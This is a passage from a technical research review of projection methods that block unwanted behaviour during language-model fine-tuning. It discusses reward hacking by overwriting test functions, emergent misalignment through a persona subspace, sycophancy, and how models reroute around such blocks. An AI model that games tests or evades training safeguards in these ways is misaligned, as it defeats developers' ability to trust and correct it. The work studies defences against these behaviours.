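| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 82.1 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 76.6 |
| Average of the four | 71.0 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| General benchmarks | 81.0 | 37.6 | 79.6 | 74.9 |

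On average, the fixed projection did no worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the new subjects, and the refreshed version did better in all four. But ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline in places. In medicine, it left the model worse than before, so matching it there doesn't show that the model learned anything useful. The learning rate may also have been too high for ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers tried six combinations of learning rate and schedule on the finance data, both projection methods beat ordinary fine-tuning in four, but ordinary fine-tuning scored highest at the lowest learning rate.

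The loss in learning is easier to see against a stronger baseline, self-distillation, which reached 88.1% in science and 79.6% in medicine. Adding the fixed projection lowered these scores to 82.9% and 74.8%, and those in the other two subjects by three to four points. On a different science dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct couldn't fit the task with 99% protected, so the researchers reduced protection to 90%. The model then learned almost as much as it did under ordinary fine-tuning, but also forgot as much.

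Projection limited learning less in larger models. After five passes through the science data, the protected model with 1.7 billion weights scored 67.1%, compared with 69.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, and lost 8 points on general benchmarks. At 14 billion weights, the protected model scored 86.5%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and lost only 0.9 points on general benchmarks. In a shorter run at 32 billion weights, the protected and ordinary models learned about equally well, but the ordinary model lost 15.6 points on general benchmarks and the protected model lost 1.0.

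Chavan and colleagues suggest that large models have far more weights than a new task needs. Counting the free dimensions supports this. Protecting 4,055 directions on each side of a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns leaves 41 free on each side, so training can adjust $41 \times 41 = 1{,}681$ independent numbers out of 16.8 million. But most of Qwen3-8B's weights are in 4,096 by 12,288 matrices, which have 41 free directions on the short side and 8,233 on the long side, or about 338,000 adjustable numbers per matrix. Across the whole model, the projection leaves about 39 million adjustable numbers, about thirteen times as many as in the rank-one LoRA described earlier. LoRA at that rank was enough to learn from mathematics rewards.

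### Room to learn an exploit

If 39 million dimensions are enough to learn science, they are probably enough to learn to overwrite a test function. Morris and colleagues needed only 13 adjustable numbers to train a model on grade-school mathematics with reinforcement learning. Shrinking the free space to block the exploit would probably fail too. Overwriting a function is simpler than solving hard programming problems, so the model would likely become unable to learn the programming skill first.

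Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse. Its updates already tend to avoid a matrix's leading directions, so a projection that blocks those directions removes little of what the model would learn from a flawed reward. Chavan and colleagues did not test this inference.

Their projection did reduce one unwanted side effect. When they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers with self-distillation, the model began citing a "reference solution" that its prompts never contained, and adding the projection made this much rarer. But training doesn't reward an invented reference the way it rewards a working exploit, so limiting how much training changes a model may work better against side effects than against exploits.

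### Does gradient surgery beat a weighted sum?

Projection is harder to justify when a simpler method works as well. In multitask learning, the simplest alternative is to minimize a weighted sum of the task losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with an unweighted sum. On three image datasets, none consistently beat the sum when training used standard regularization and each run was stopped at its best point. On a dataset with 40 facial attributes, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the sum.

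They also repeated the robot-arm experiments in which Yu and colleagues had found a large advantage for PCGrad. With normalized rewards and other standard improvements, the plain sum matched PCGrad on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant, and PCGrad took more than a week to run, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. The original advantage may therefore have come largely from a weak baseline.

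The similar results have a mathematical explanation. Kurin and colleagues prove that, for any number of tasks, PCGrad amounts to a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights of at least 1 that change during training.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether changing the task weights has any benefit. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, with French making up from 10% to 90% of the examples. The results formed a curve of the best available trade-offs, which PCGrad and similar methods matched but did not improve on. In most runs, these methods' implied task weights barely changed. With French and Romanian, about 30% of one language and 70% of the other gave the best results on both, while the gradient methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse on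 new text. Computing separate gradients also cut training speed by more than half. Using the extra computation for a larger model improved both languages.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gives the best theoretical reply. It proves for linear networks that when tasks compete for too little capacity, fixed loss weights generally can't reach every good compromise. Suppose a model can reach only three pairs of losses on two tasks: $(0, 10)$, $(10, 0)$ and $(6, 6)$. Minimizing a weighted sum never selects $(6, 6)$, because its weighted average is always 6, while at least one of the other pairs has an average of 5 or less. But when a network is wide enough to solve every task at once, any positive weights lead to the same optimum. A large language model learning a narrow skill may be closer to this case.

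Projection might still save the developer from searching for good weights. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports that its method finds the best weights in a single run, though the differences between the methods it compares are small.

Later tests of PCGrad outside language models have been mostly unfavorable. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 59.7% with PCGrad and 63.3% without it on 50 robot-arm tasks. A method that adjusts loss weights without computing a separate gradient for each task reached 74.5%. They found conflicting gradients in the critic, a network that predicts future rewards, but not in the policy, which chooses actions. Group relative policy optimization has no critic, so language models trained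 with it may have fewer of these conflicts.

Language models can still have conflicts between domains. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and chat. PCGrad raised the average score from 25.9 to 30.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.4 to 44.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Applying it separately to each module of the network raised the scores slightly more, to 30.2 and 44.9. These are the most encouraging results for gradient surgery in this setting. The researchers also varied the mix of training data for Qwen, and even a model trained on 90% mathematics didn't match one trained only on mathematics. But they didn't search the mixes as thoroughly as Xin and colleagues did, so a well-chosen mix might have closed much of the gap.

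In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method beat the best competing methods by more than 0.4 points on both scores. Most of the gain came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed, and projecting conflicting gradients added less. They write the whole update as a weighted sum with changing weights, so the result supports adaptive weighting more than projection.

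### A projection as an adaptive penalty

The same equivalence applies to blocking a behavior. Let $g$ be the training loss gradient and $u$ the gradient of the unwanted answers' average log-probability. With plain gradient descent, the one-sided blocking rule takes the step

$$-\eta\,(g + \mu u), \qquad \mu = \frac{\max(0,\, -g \cdot u)}{u \cdot u}$$

This is the step for a loss with an added penalty of $\mu$ times that log-probability. The projection sets $\mu$ at each step to the smallest value that stops the behavior from growing. For example, with $g = (-3, -1)$, $u = (1, 2)$ and a learning rate of 0.01, that value is 1:

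| Penalty weight | Fall in training loss | Change in unwanted log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | +0.025 |
| 1 (same as the projection) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.05 |

If the required penalty weight stayed nearly constant, a tuned penalty would work as well as projection and be simpler, but in reinforcement learning that weight probably changes a lot. The reward doesn't reinforce an exploit until the model samples one, and the reinforcement can then grow quickly, so a fixed penalty might be too strong at first and too weak later. It also keeps lowering the exploit's log-probability after the exploit has become negligible, which could damage related skills. But a penalty can reverse earlier growth in the exploit's probability, while projection only tries to prevent more. A penalty that applies only when the log-probability exceeds its starting value would avoid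 needless suppression and could still reverse that growth.

The equivalence doesn't extend to every projection. Blocking several behaviors separately requires a changing weight for each. A subspace taken from a matrix's singular directions doesn't correspond to any particular loss, so adjusting loss weights generally can't reproduce the projection.

Chavan and colleagues compared their subspace with a KL penalty. On the finance data, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 66.0% and the general benchmark average from 23.6% to 10.6%, while the 99% projection preserved general performance. But they computed the penalty only on answers to the finance questions and tried just three strengths. A penalty that also covered general prompts might have done much better.

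### When the skill and the exploit overlap

In continual learning, overlap between tasks can help. But when blocking an exploit, the developer wants to keep one behavior and stop another, so any direction they share causes a conflict. For example, a model may read test code to understand what a program should do, but it also needs to read that code to overwrite the tests.

Suppose three weights control reading test code, writing correct solutions and overwriting tests, respectively. The gradient of log-probability is $s = (1, 1, 0)$ for the honest skill and $e = (1, 0, 1)$ for the exploit, so their cosine is 0.5. Projecting out $e$ changes an honest update from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which keeps 75% of the progress on the skill.

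The developer could instead block only the part of $e$ perpendicular to $s$, namely $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$. Honest updates then pass unchanged, but an update toward the exploit becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. This still raises the exploit's log-probability at a quarter of the original rate.

| Direction blocked | Honest progress kept | Exploit growth kept |
|---|---|---|
| The whole exploit gradient | 75% | 0% |
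| Only the part perpendicular to the skill | 100% | 25% |

An orthogonal projection can keep all of the useful direction $s$ and remove all of the exploit direction $e$ only if the two are perpendicular, because the space it keeps is perpendicular to the space it removes. If the cosine between $s$ and $e$ is $\rho$, removing all of $e$ keeps a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the honest progress, which is 91% at a cosine of 0.3 and 19% at 0.9.

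In this example, blocking the whole exploit seems the better choice. It removes a quarter of the honest progress, so training takes about a third more steps if progress continues at the same rate. The narrower block lets through a quarter of the push toward the exploit, which only makes hacking take about four times as long. Under the narrower block, honest training would also make the exploit more likely, since a model that reads tests better is better prepared to overwrite them.

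The lost progress adds up when the developer blocks several exploits. If the honest gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with each of five perpendicular exploit directions, blocking all five keeps 55% of the progress, and blocking eleven such directions would keep 1%. Before training, a developer can estimate this reduction by computing the gradient on a set of honest solutions, projecting it, and checking how much of its squared length remains.

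## Does blocking a direction block the behavior?

A projection that interferes little with useful learning may be blocking the wrong thing. In one experiment, removing a few directions from a language model's activations during fine-tuning eliminated emergent misalignment, while blocking weight updates along the same directions had no effect. The two projections leave different parts of the model free to change.

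### Activations and weight updates

Suppose the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that represent an unwanted trait. An activation projection replaces the residual stream vector $h$ with

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

on every forward pass. Later layers then receive nothing along $Q$, whichever earlier layer wrote it. The backward pass goes through the same projection, so earlier layers also get no gradient for writing along $Q$.

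The weight projection described earlier, $(I - QQ^\top)\,\Delta W$, only prevents the update from changing how much a matrix adds along $Q$ for a given input. The original weights still write along $Q$, so the matrix's output along $Q$ can change if training other parts of the model changes its input.

For example, suppose an earlier weight $w_1$ feeds a writing weight $w_2$, so that the trait's activation is $w_1 w_2$. If the weights start at 0.1 and 1, the activation is 0.1. A weight projection freezes $w_2$, but training can still raise $w_1$ to 2, which makes the activation 20 times as large. An activation projection would hold the activation at zero for any weights.

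The activation's gradient with respect to the two weights is $(1, 0.1)$, so freezing $w_2$ blocks only 1% of the gradient's squared length. To block all of it, the trainer has to backpropagate from the activation to every trainable weight. The vector $u$ in the earlier blocking rule covers even more. It is the gradient of the unwanted answers' log-probability, so to first order it includes every way the trainable weights can make those answers more likely, including by making later layers respond more strongly to the trait.

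### A persona subspace in a frozen model

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf extracted the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model first answered a question under a neutral prompt. It then processed that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious and helpful. Since the answer was the same both times, the difference in the model's activations came from the prompt's description of the writer.

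Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and used an SVD to find the four leading directions in each field. The average overlap between fields was 0.513, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008, so the model represents a reckless writer in partly the same way across topics. For the experiments, Nadaf used up to four such directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

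These directions can cause misalignment by themselves. When Nadaf added the leading direction to the original model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as the strength of the addition increased. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

### The same subspace blocked in two places

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice, which normally causes broad misalignment. Some runs projected the persona subspace out of the activations on every forward pass during training, with the projection turned off before testing. Others projected the subspace out of the weight gradient, and a third set kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. Nadaf measured broad misalignment as the share of misaligned answers to questions outside finance. The narrow score is the share of financial questions that the model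 answered with the kind of bad advice it was trained on.

| Treatment during fine-tuning | Kinds of matrix trained | Broad misalignment | Narrow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 7 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 7 | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| None | 2 | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 2 | 26.6% | 0.819 |
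| Only that part of the weight gradient kept | 2 | 11.5% | 0.507 |

With the activation projection, the model gave no misaligned answers in 2,100 attempts across three training runs. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the projection. The model also gave no misaligned answers when it trained on reckless sports advice with the projection.

The random subspace is a weaker control than it seems. It had as many directions as the persona subspace, but the model probably uses four random directions out of 5,120 far less than it uses the persona directions. Removing other heavily used directions might also disrupt the training. Nadaf did not test this, but did repeat the experiment after removing the part of the persona subspace that overlapped with the model's usual assistant character, and misalignment stayed at zero.

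The activation runs trained seven kinds of matrix in each layer, while the weight runs trained only the two kinds that write into the residual stream, so each result is best compared with its own untreated run. Treated and untreated runs differ clearly within each group, but all the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning of one model.

The last row shows that updates confined to the persona subspace can cause some misalignment, though the row above it shows that such updates aren't necessary for it. Nadaf did not test updates confined to an equally small random subspace, so the 11.5% may have little to do with these particular directions.

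### The narrow behavior disappeared too

The activation projection also eliminated the behavior in the training data, which was giving bad financial advice. Nadaf had required the score for this narrow behavior to stay within 0.05 of its untreated value, but it fell from 0.902 to zero. Losing this behavior matters little, but a projection that removed a useful skill along with an exploit would defeat the purpose of training.

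Nadaf suggests that giving reckless financial advice may be part of the reckless persona. The projection may also have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, and the experiment can't rule this out. The narrow score is little help in testing this because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the broad misalignment score, so anything that makes all answers more aligned lowers both.

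Alternatively, the model may have learned the bad advice in a form that works only while the projection is on. Turning the projection off restored activations that had been zero throughout fine-tuning, which could have changed the model's behavior. Testing the model with the projection still on would help settle this.

The narrow behavior can survive when it depends less on the persona. Insecure code, unlike reckless financial advice, can be written without portraying a reckless person. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code while removing one persona direction from the activations in its late layers. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code almost as often as the control did (8.0% compared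 with 10.4%). Two further pairs of runs gave similar reductions in misalignment.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning, using interpretability tools to choose the directions. They also turned the projection off for testing. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf points out that finding those directions requires a model that is already misaligned, whereas the persona subspace came from the original model.

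### Why the weight projection had no effect

Nadaf explains the difference by saying that the model reads the persona from a few activation directions, while the weight changes that install it mostly point in other directions. The projection used an activation direction as if it were the right weight direction, which can fail, as the example with $w_1$ and $w_2$ shows. Nadaf identifies the correct weight direction as the gradient of the persona's activation with respect to the weights, and calls it the "functional pullback". Computing it would take one backward pass per probe, but Nadaf did not try it.

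Measurements by Drake and Eberstadt support this explanation. When LoRA training on insecure code made their model misaligned, the updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream were 3.7 times as concentrated along the persona direction as expected by chance. Because the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, that is still only about 0.07% of the updates' squared length. Projecting out that direction would leave the other 99.93% unchanged.

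Nadaf also tried blocking weight directions that fine-tuning demonstrably uses. Nadaf derived eight such directions, called the "write core", from the weight changes of three already misaligned models. An ordinary fine-tuning run put 17.1% of its writing updates into this core, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. Projecting the core out of the gradient lowered that share to 0.08%, so Adam did not undo the projection, whereas it did in Chavan and colleagues' test, which left far fewer directions free.

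Blocking the write core reduced the share of misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf also measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities the model assigned to misaligned and aligned answers. Blocking the write core lowered this value by 0.541, which multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by about 0.58. Blocking eight random directions lowered it by 0.149, a factor of about 0.86. When Nadaf grouped results by question, the effect of blocking the write core narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.052$).

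The side effect of blocking the write core was larger. The corresponding log-scale measure of the model's willingness to write a convincing villain or explain malware on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas blocking random directions left it at 9.56. The write core therefore matters to how the model portrays bad characters, but the model could become misaligned without changing the core. Even in the ordinary run, 83% of the writing updates lay outside it.

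### Edits after training

Nadaf next tested whether editing the weights directly could remove the disposition. Subtracting the persona component from the weight changes of the three misaligned models did not selectively reduce misalignment. That component was only 0.3% of the total change. Nadaf also tried to remove a general misaligned disposition while keeping the ability to write bad characters, but this reduced the ability more than the disposition.

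In the most informative test, Nadaf edited the original model by removing the persona subspace from six of its 96 writing matrices, then added the persona direction back to the activations at increasing strengths. Misaligned answers became more probable at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear, which the other 90 matrices could still write to.

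These three failures are not fully independent, because all the edits treated activation directions as weight directions. Nadaf also measured only the probabilities of prepared answers and did not have the edited models generate their own answers. Removing the write core after training remains untested.

Removing the subspace from activations at test time worked better than editing weights. It lowered misalignment in a finished misaligned model from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace left it at 28.2%. The effect was much weaker than that of removing the subspace throughout training. Either the finished model's misalignment also runs through other directions, or intervening on three layers at test time is not enough.

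### Would the gradient of misaligned answers do better?

Using the gradient of misaligned answers avoids the mistake of treating activation directions as weight directions, but the first training step on insecure code overlapped with this gradient no more than the first step on harmless chat did. Before training, Nadaf computed the gradient of the difference in log-probability between misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. The first Adam step on insecure code had an average cosine of 0.019 with this gradient, far more than a random direction would have, but the first step on ordinary harmless chat had a cosine of 0.023.

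The first step on insecure code raised the log-probability difference slightly more than one on the educational version of the same code, so the intent behind the data affects the gradient from the start. But most of what the gradient detects happens in any fine-tuning, and blocking it could therefore interfere with harmless training too.

The complete weight changes of the three misaligned models also overlapped with this gradient a fifth to a seventh as much as the first training step on insecure code did. A blocking direction computed only at the start would therefore cover little of the weight change that eventually made those models misaligned. Recomputing the direction during training might help, as it does with other gradients that become outdated, but Nadaf did not test this.

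### Adding or subtracting the direction

A trainer can also add the unwanted direction to the activations during training and stop adding it afterward. Chen and colleagues proposed this method, preventative steering, in 2025. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write it as

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

where $e$ is the average difference between activations on evil and helpful answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding an evil direction to prevent evil behavior sounds backward. But if the treatment already supplies the activation that helps the model fit the bad data, the weights don't have to learn to produce it.

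Suppose the model fits its training data best when the trait's activation is 3, and that its weights initially contribute 0. The different treatments then leave different activations behind:

| Treatment during training | Activation after the treatment stops |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Add 3 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 | 6 |
| Project the activation to zero | 0 |

If the training loss favors an activation of 3 and we subtract 3 from it during training, the weights learn to produce 6. A projection doesn't cause this overcompensation. It keeps the activation at zero whatever the weights produce, so they get no gradient for producing more.

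Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting the persona direction from a model's activations during fine-tuning increased misalignment. When they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice this way, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs. When they steered away from random directions instead, misalignment was 15% to 19%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, steering away from the persona direction raised misalignment from 19% to 28%.

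Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. Their experiment supports this for subtraction, but they did not test projection on that data. Nadaf tested projection on openly harmful financial and sports advice, and it eliminated broad misalignment. The two studies used different models and trained different weights, but the sign of the intervention seems a more likely explanation for the backfiring than the openness of the harm.

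In supervised fine-tuning, Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 96.6% across four datasets. On medical advice, the misalignment rate fell from 19.75% to 0.17%. The effect on the narrow behavior varied. The rate of insecure code hardly changed, but the rate of bad legal advice fell from 22.7% to 3.9%.

Steering failed in reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics with GRPO, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering. It stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% at the strength they had used in supervised training. One likely reason is that the steered model writes its own training answers, so the added direction also changes the data it learns from.

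Mixing ordinary instruction examples into the mathematics training left accuracy at 91% or higher. In supervised training, adding 5% of carefully selected examples reduced misalignment by 94.3% and preserved the narrow behavior on all four datasets. Replaying good behavior therefore protected the models almost as well as preventative steering and damaged learning less.

### Another route, or the wrong directions?

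A model can become misaligned despite a projection because the projection didn't cover the weights responsible, or because training produced the behavior through a different representation. The first explanation is enough to explain why Nadaf's weight projection failed. Measuring the persona's activation after fine-tuning would test this. If the activation rose as much as in an unprotected run, weights outside the projection must have produced it. If it stayed low while the model became misaligned, the model must have used a different representation.

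There is better evidence of rerouting from a method that penalizes activations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after it became misaligned. They kept features that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in the misaligned one. If $z_k$ is such a feature's activation and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its value in the original model, the training loss gains a penalty of

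$$\lambda \sum_k \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2$$

This form applies to features that rise with misalignment. It adds $9\lambda$ when such a feature rises from 2 to 5 and nothing when it falls from 2 to 1. The sign is reversed for features that fall with misalignment.

Across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the narrow task by only about 4%. But misalignment returned with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had started using other features or layers. The penalty acted on one layer and discouraged the features without blocking them, so a projection at several layers may be harder to avoid.

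Fixed projections can also fail this way. Fel and colleagues extend their analysis of re-encoding to deeper networks and prove that earlier layers can still write the unwanted feature along new directions. When they refreshed the projection only occasionally, the model rebuilt the feature between updates, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of its variation. Removing the rebuilt direction then lowered accuracy to 0.50, below the 0.652 the model could have reached without the feature, because that direction overlapped with the one carrying the useful information.

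A direction extracted using one dataset may also miss misalignment caused by another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from several fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. Nadaf found more overlap between fields, but extracted those directions from descriptions of a writer, not from models that were already misaligned.

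A model that shows no misalignment on standard questions may still show it when prompts contain certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues found this cue-dependent misalignment after further training on harmless examples, and also when they diluted bad data with good data or used prompts that explain away the bad behavior. They did not test projection. Tests of a model trained with its persona activations removed should include prompts that might recreate its training conditions.

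The risk that a model learns a blocked behavior through other directions is greater for reward hacking than for emergent misalignment, because a working exploit still earns reward after a projection blocks the usual direction. An activation projection that prevents emergent misalignment could therefore fail to prevent reward hacking.

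## Does projection preserve alignment and capability in fine-tuned language models?

Most tests of projection in language models use it to preserve good behavior. Some researchers try to keep a model aligned while it learns a new task, and others try to keep its general abilities intact while it learns to refuse harmful requests. Projection often helps in both cases, though several of the experiments can't separate its effect from that of a KL penalty or of extra training on good examples.

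### Seven methods with 300 good answers

Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model broadly misaligned. They wanted it to learn the bad advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. The goal sounds odd, but it stands in for any training data that teaches something useful in one context and harmful in others. To protect the model's general alignment, they had only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They compared seven methods:

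- training on the 300 examples along with the medical data, sometimes with extra weight
- a KL penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities on those examples close to the original model's
- a similar penalty on changes in the model's activations
- gradient projection before the optimizer, with the 300 examples as the probe set
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one
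- Safe LoRA, which projects the LoRA weight changes onto a subspace computed from the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base version
- O-LoRA, which trains one adapter on the good answers and another on the task, and keeps the two in orthogonal subspaces

The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere, ahead of gradient projection. Mixing in the good answers without giving them extra weight made general alignment slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the task. Safe LoRA did worst of the plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it out of the plots. Results varied little between runs.

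The KL penalty probably worked better than mixing because Qwen3-8B had not written the 300 answers. Mixing trains the model to imitate them, while the KL penalty penalizes departures from the model's own earlier behavior. A projection that uses the ordinary loss gradient shares some of mixing's weakness, since it protects the probability of those particular answers. O-LoRA may have failed because the model's alignment is stored in its original weights. An adapter trained on the 300 answers contains only what the model still had to learn from them, so keeping the task's updates orthogonal to that adapter protects little else.

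### Where the KL penalty applies

A KL penalty can also prevent useful learning, depending on which examples it covers. Kaczér and colleagues applied one to the training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the broad misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 19.75% to 1.58%, but the rate of bad medical advice also fell, from 51.7% to 35.8%. They then trained the model on algebra problems in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. On reading questions in Faroese, however, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

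This penalty discourages any change, good or bad, in how the model answers the training prompts. The penalty in the seven-method comparison applied only to the separate set of good answers, so the model was freer to learn the task.

### Projection in a sycophancy test

Projection did better in the other experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. They trained a Gemma model with about two billion weights to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it, so the model always agreed. After training, the model was better at this task and at remainder problems, but it also agreed more often with wrong claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted agreement with a wrong claim as sycophancy only if the model answered the same question correctly when asked directly.

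The protective examples showed the model rejecting wrong claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and low sycophancy, while the KL and activation penalties also looked promising. But the 95% confidence intervals over six training runs were wide, so the ranking could easily change with more runs. Projection in this form also has no strength setting, so a developer who needs more protection can't turn it up as they could with a penalty.

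Safe LoRA performed poorly here too. The researchers suggest that the difference between the base and aligned weights captures refusals but not resistance to flattery, which post-training may even weaken. A subspace that protects one part of alignment can therefore leave another unprotected.

### Protection stays close to the probe examples

The protective examples reduced sycophancy on greatest common divisor problems only when they were also about greatest common divisors.

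Azarbal and colleagues studied this pattern in a toy task. They taught a small Gemma model to name a color based on a point's position and a trigger word from one of seven categories, including animals, foods, and positive and negative emotions. Once the model did this perfectly, they trained it to give different colors for positive emotions only. It learned the change, but its accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

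The researchers then added examples with a single trigger word from one other category. The model relearned that word but usually not the rest of its category. The exception was random strings, where training on one string restored much of the accuracy on the others. With five words from a category, accuracy also began to rise in categories that the added examples didn't cover. Accuracy recovered most slowly for negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one the researchers had changed.

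These toy experiments used mixed training data, so they don't directly show how broadly projection protects good behavior. If the same pattern holds, the good behaviors most similar to what training changes will be the hardest to preserve. For reward hacking, that would be honest work on problems with exploitable tests. Probe examples of honesty in ordinary conversation might then do little to protect it.

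The variety of the examples matters as well as their subject. Mixing worked better when Azarbal and colleagues replaced their good answers, only 221 of which were unique, with a more diverse safety dataset. Variety may also explain why mixing did well for Kaczér and colleagues, who added about 270 random examples from a broad set of instructions and cut the misalignment caused by medical advice to 4.42%. They lowered it further, to 1.48%, by leaving out refusals and choosing examples to which several misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. A developer could choose the probes for a projection in the same way, though Kaczér and colleagues did not test projection.

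### Projecting a customer's gradient

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have a more direct problem, because a few harmful examples in the customer's data can undo the model's refusals. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, combine projection with continued safety training. At each step, they compute one gradient on the customer's data and another on a batch drawn from 100 safety examples. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting component from the customer's gradient, and in every case they add the safety gradient:

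$$g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$$

The safety gradient comes from a KL loss, which compares the model's output probabilities on harmful prompts with the original model's. The weight $\rho$ is normally 1.

They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, using 1,000 examples that mixed film-review classification with harmful questions and answers. The table gives the share of answers to harmful prompts that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe:

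| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

The model still learned to classify reviews, averaging 93.7% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method also kept unsafe answers to an average of 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

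It's unclear how much of this success comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients when the customer's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection removes only 0.25% of the gradient's squared length. As with PCGrad, the projection also amounts to changing the loss weights.

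If the two gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.05 raises the weight on safety from 1 to 1.05, which would hardly matter. If the safety gradient is a tenth as long, the weight rises to 1.5. The KL gradient is short while the model remains close to the original, so the projection could matter more at that stage. But raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the unsafe share only from 4.4% to 3.4% at best, so the exact weight seems to make little difference.

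The researchers don't report a run with the same KL loss and no projection, which would show whether projection itself helps. Their comparison with mixing doesn't show this either, because SafeGrad also uses more safety examples per step. It adds a full safety batch at every step, whereas mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others makes about one example in eleven a safety example.

With only ten safety examples, the KL loss kept unsafe answers to 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary supervised loss. The KL version's GPU memory use multiplied by running time was nearly four times that of ordinary fine-tuning. The safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts came from closely related datasets, which favors any method whose protection works only on prompts similar to its probes.

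### Keeping general abilities during safety training

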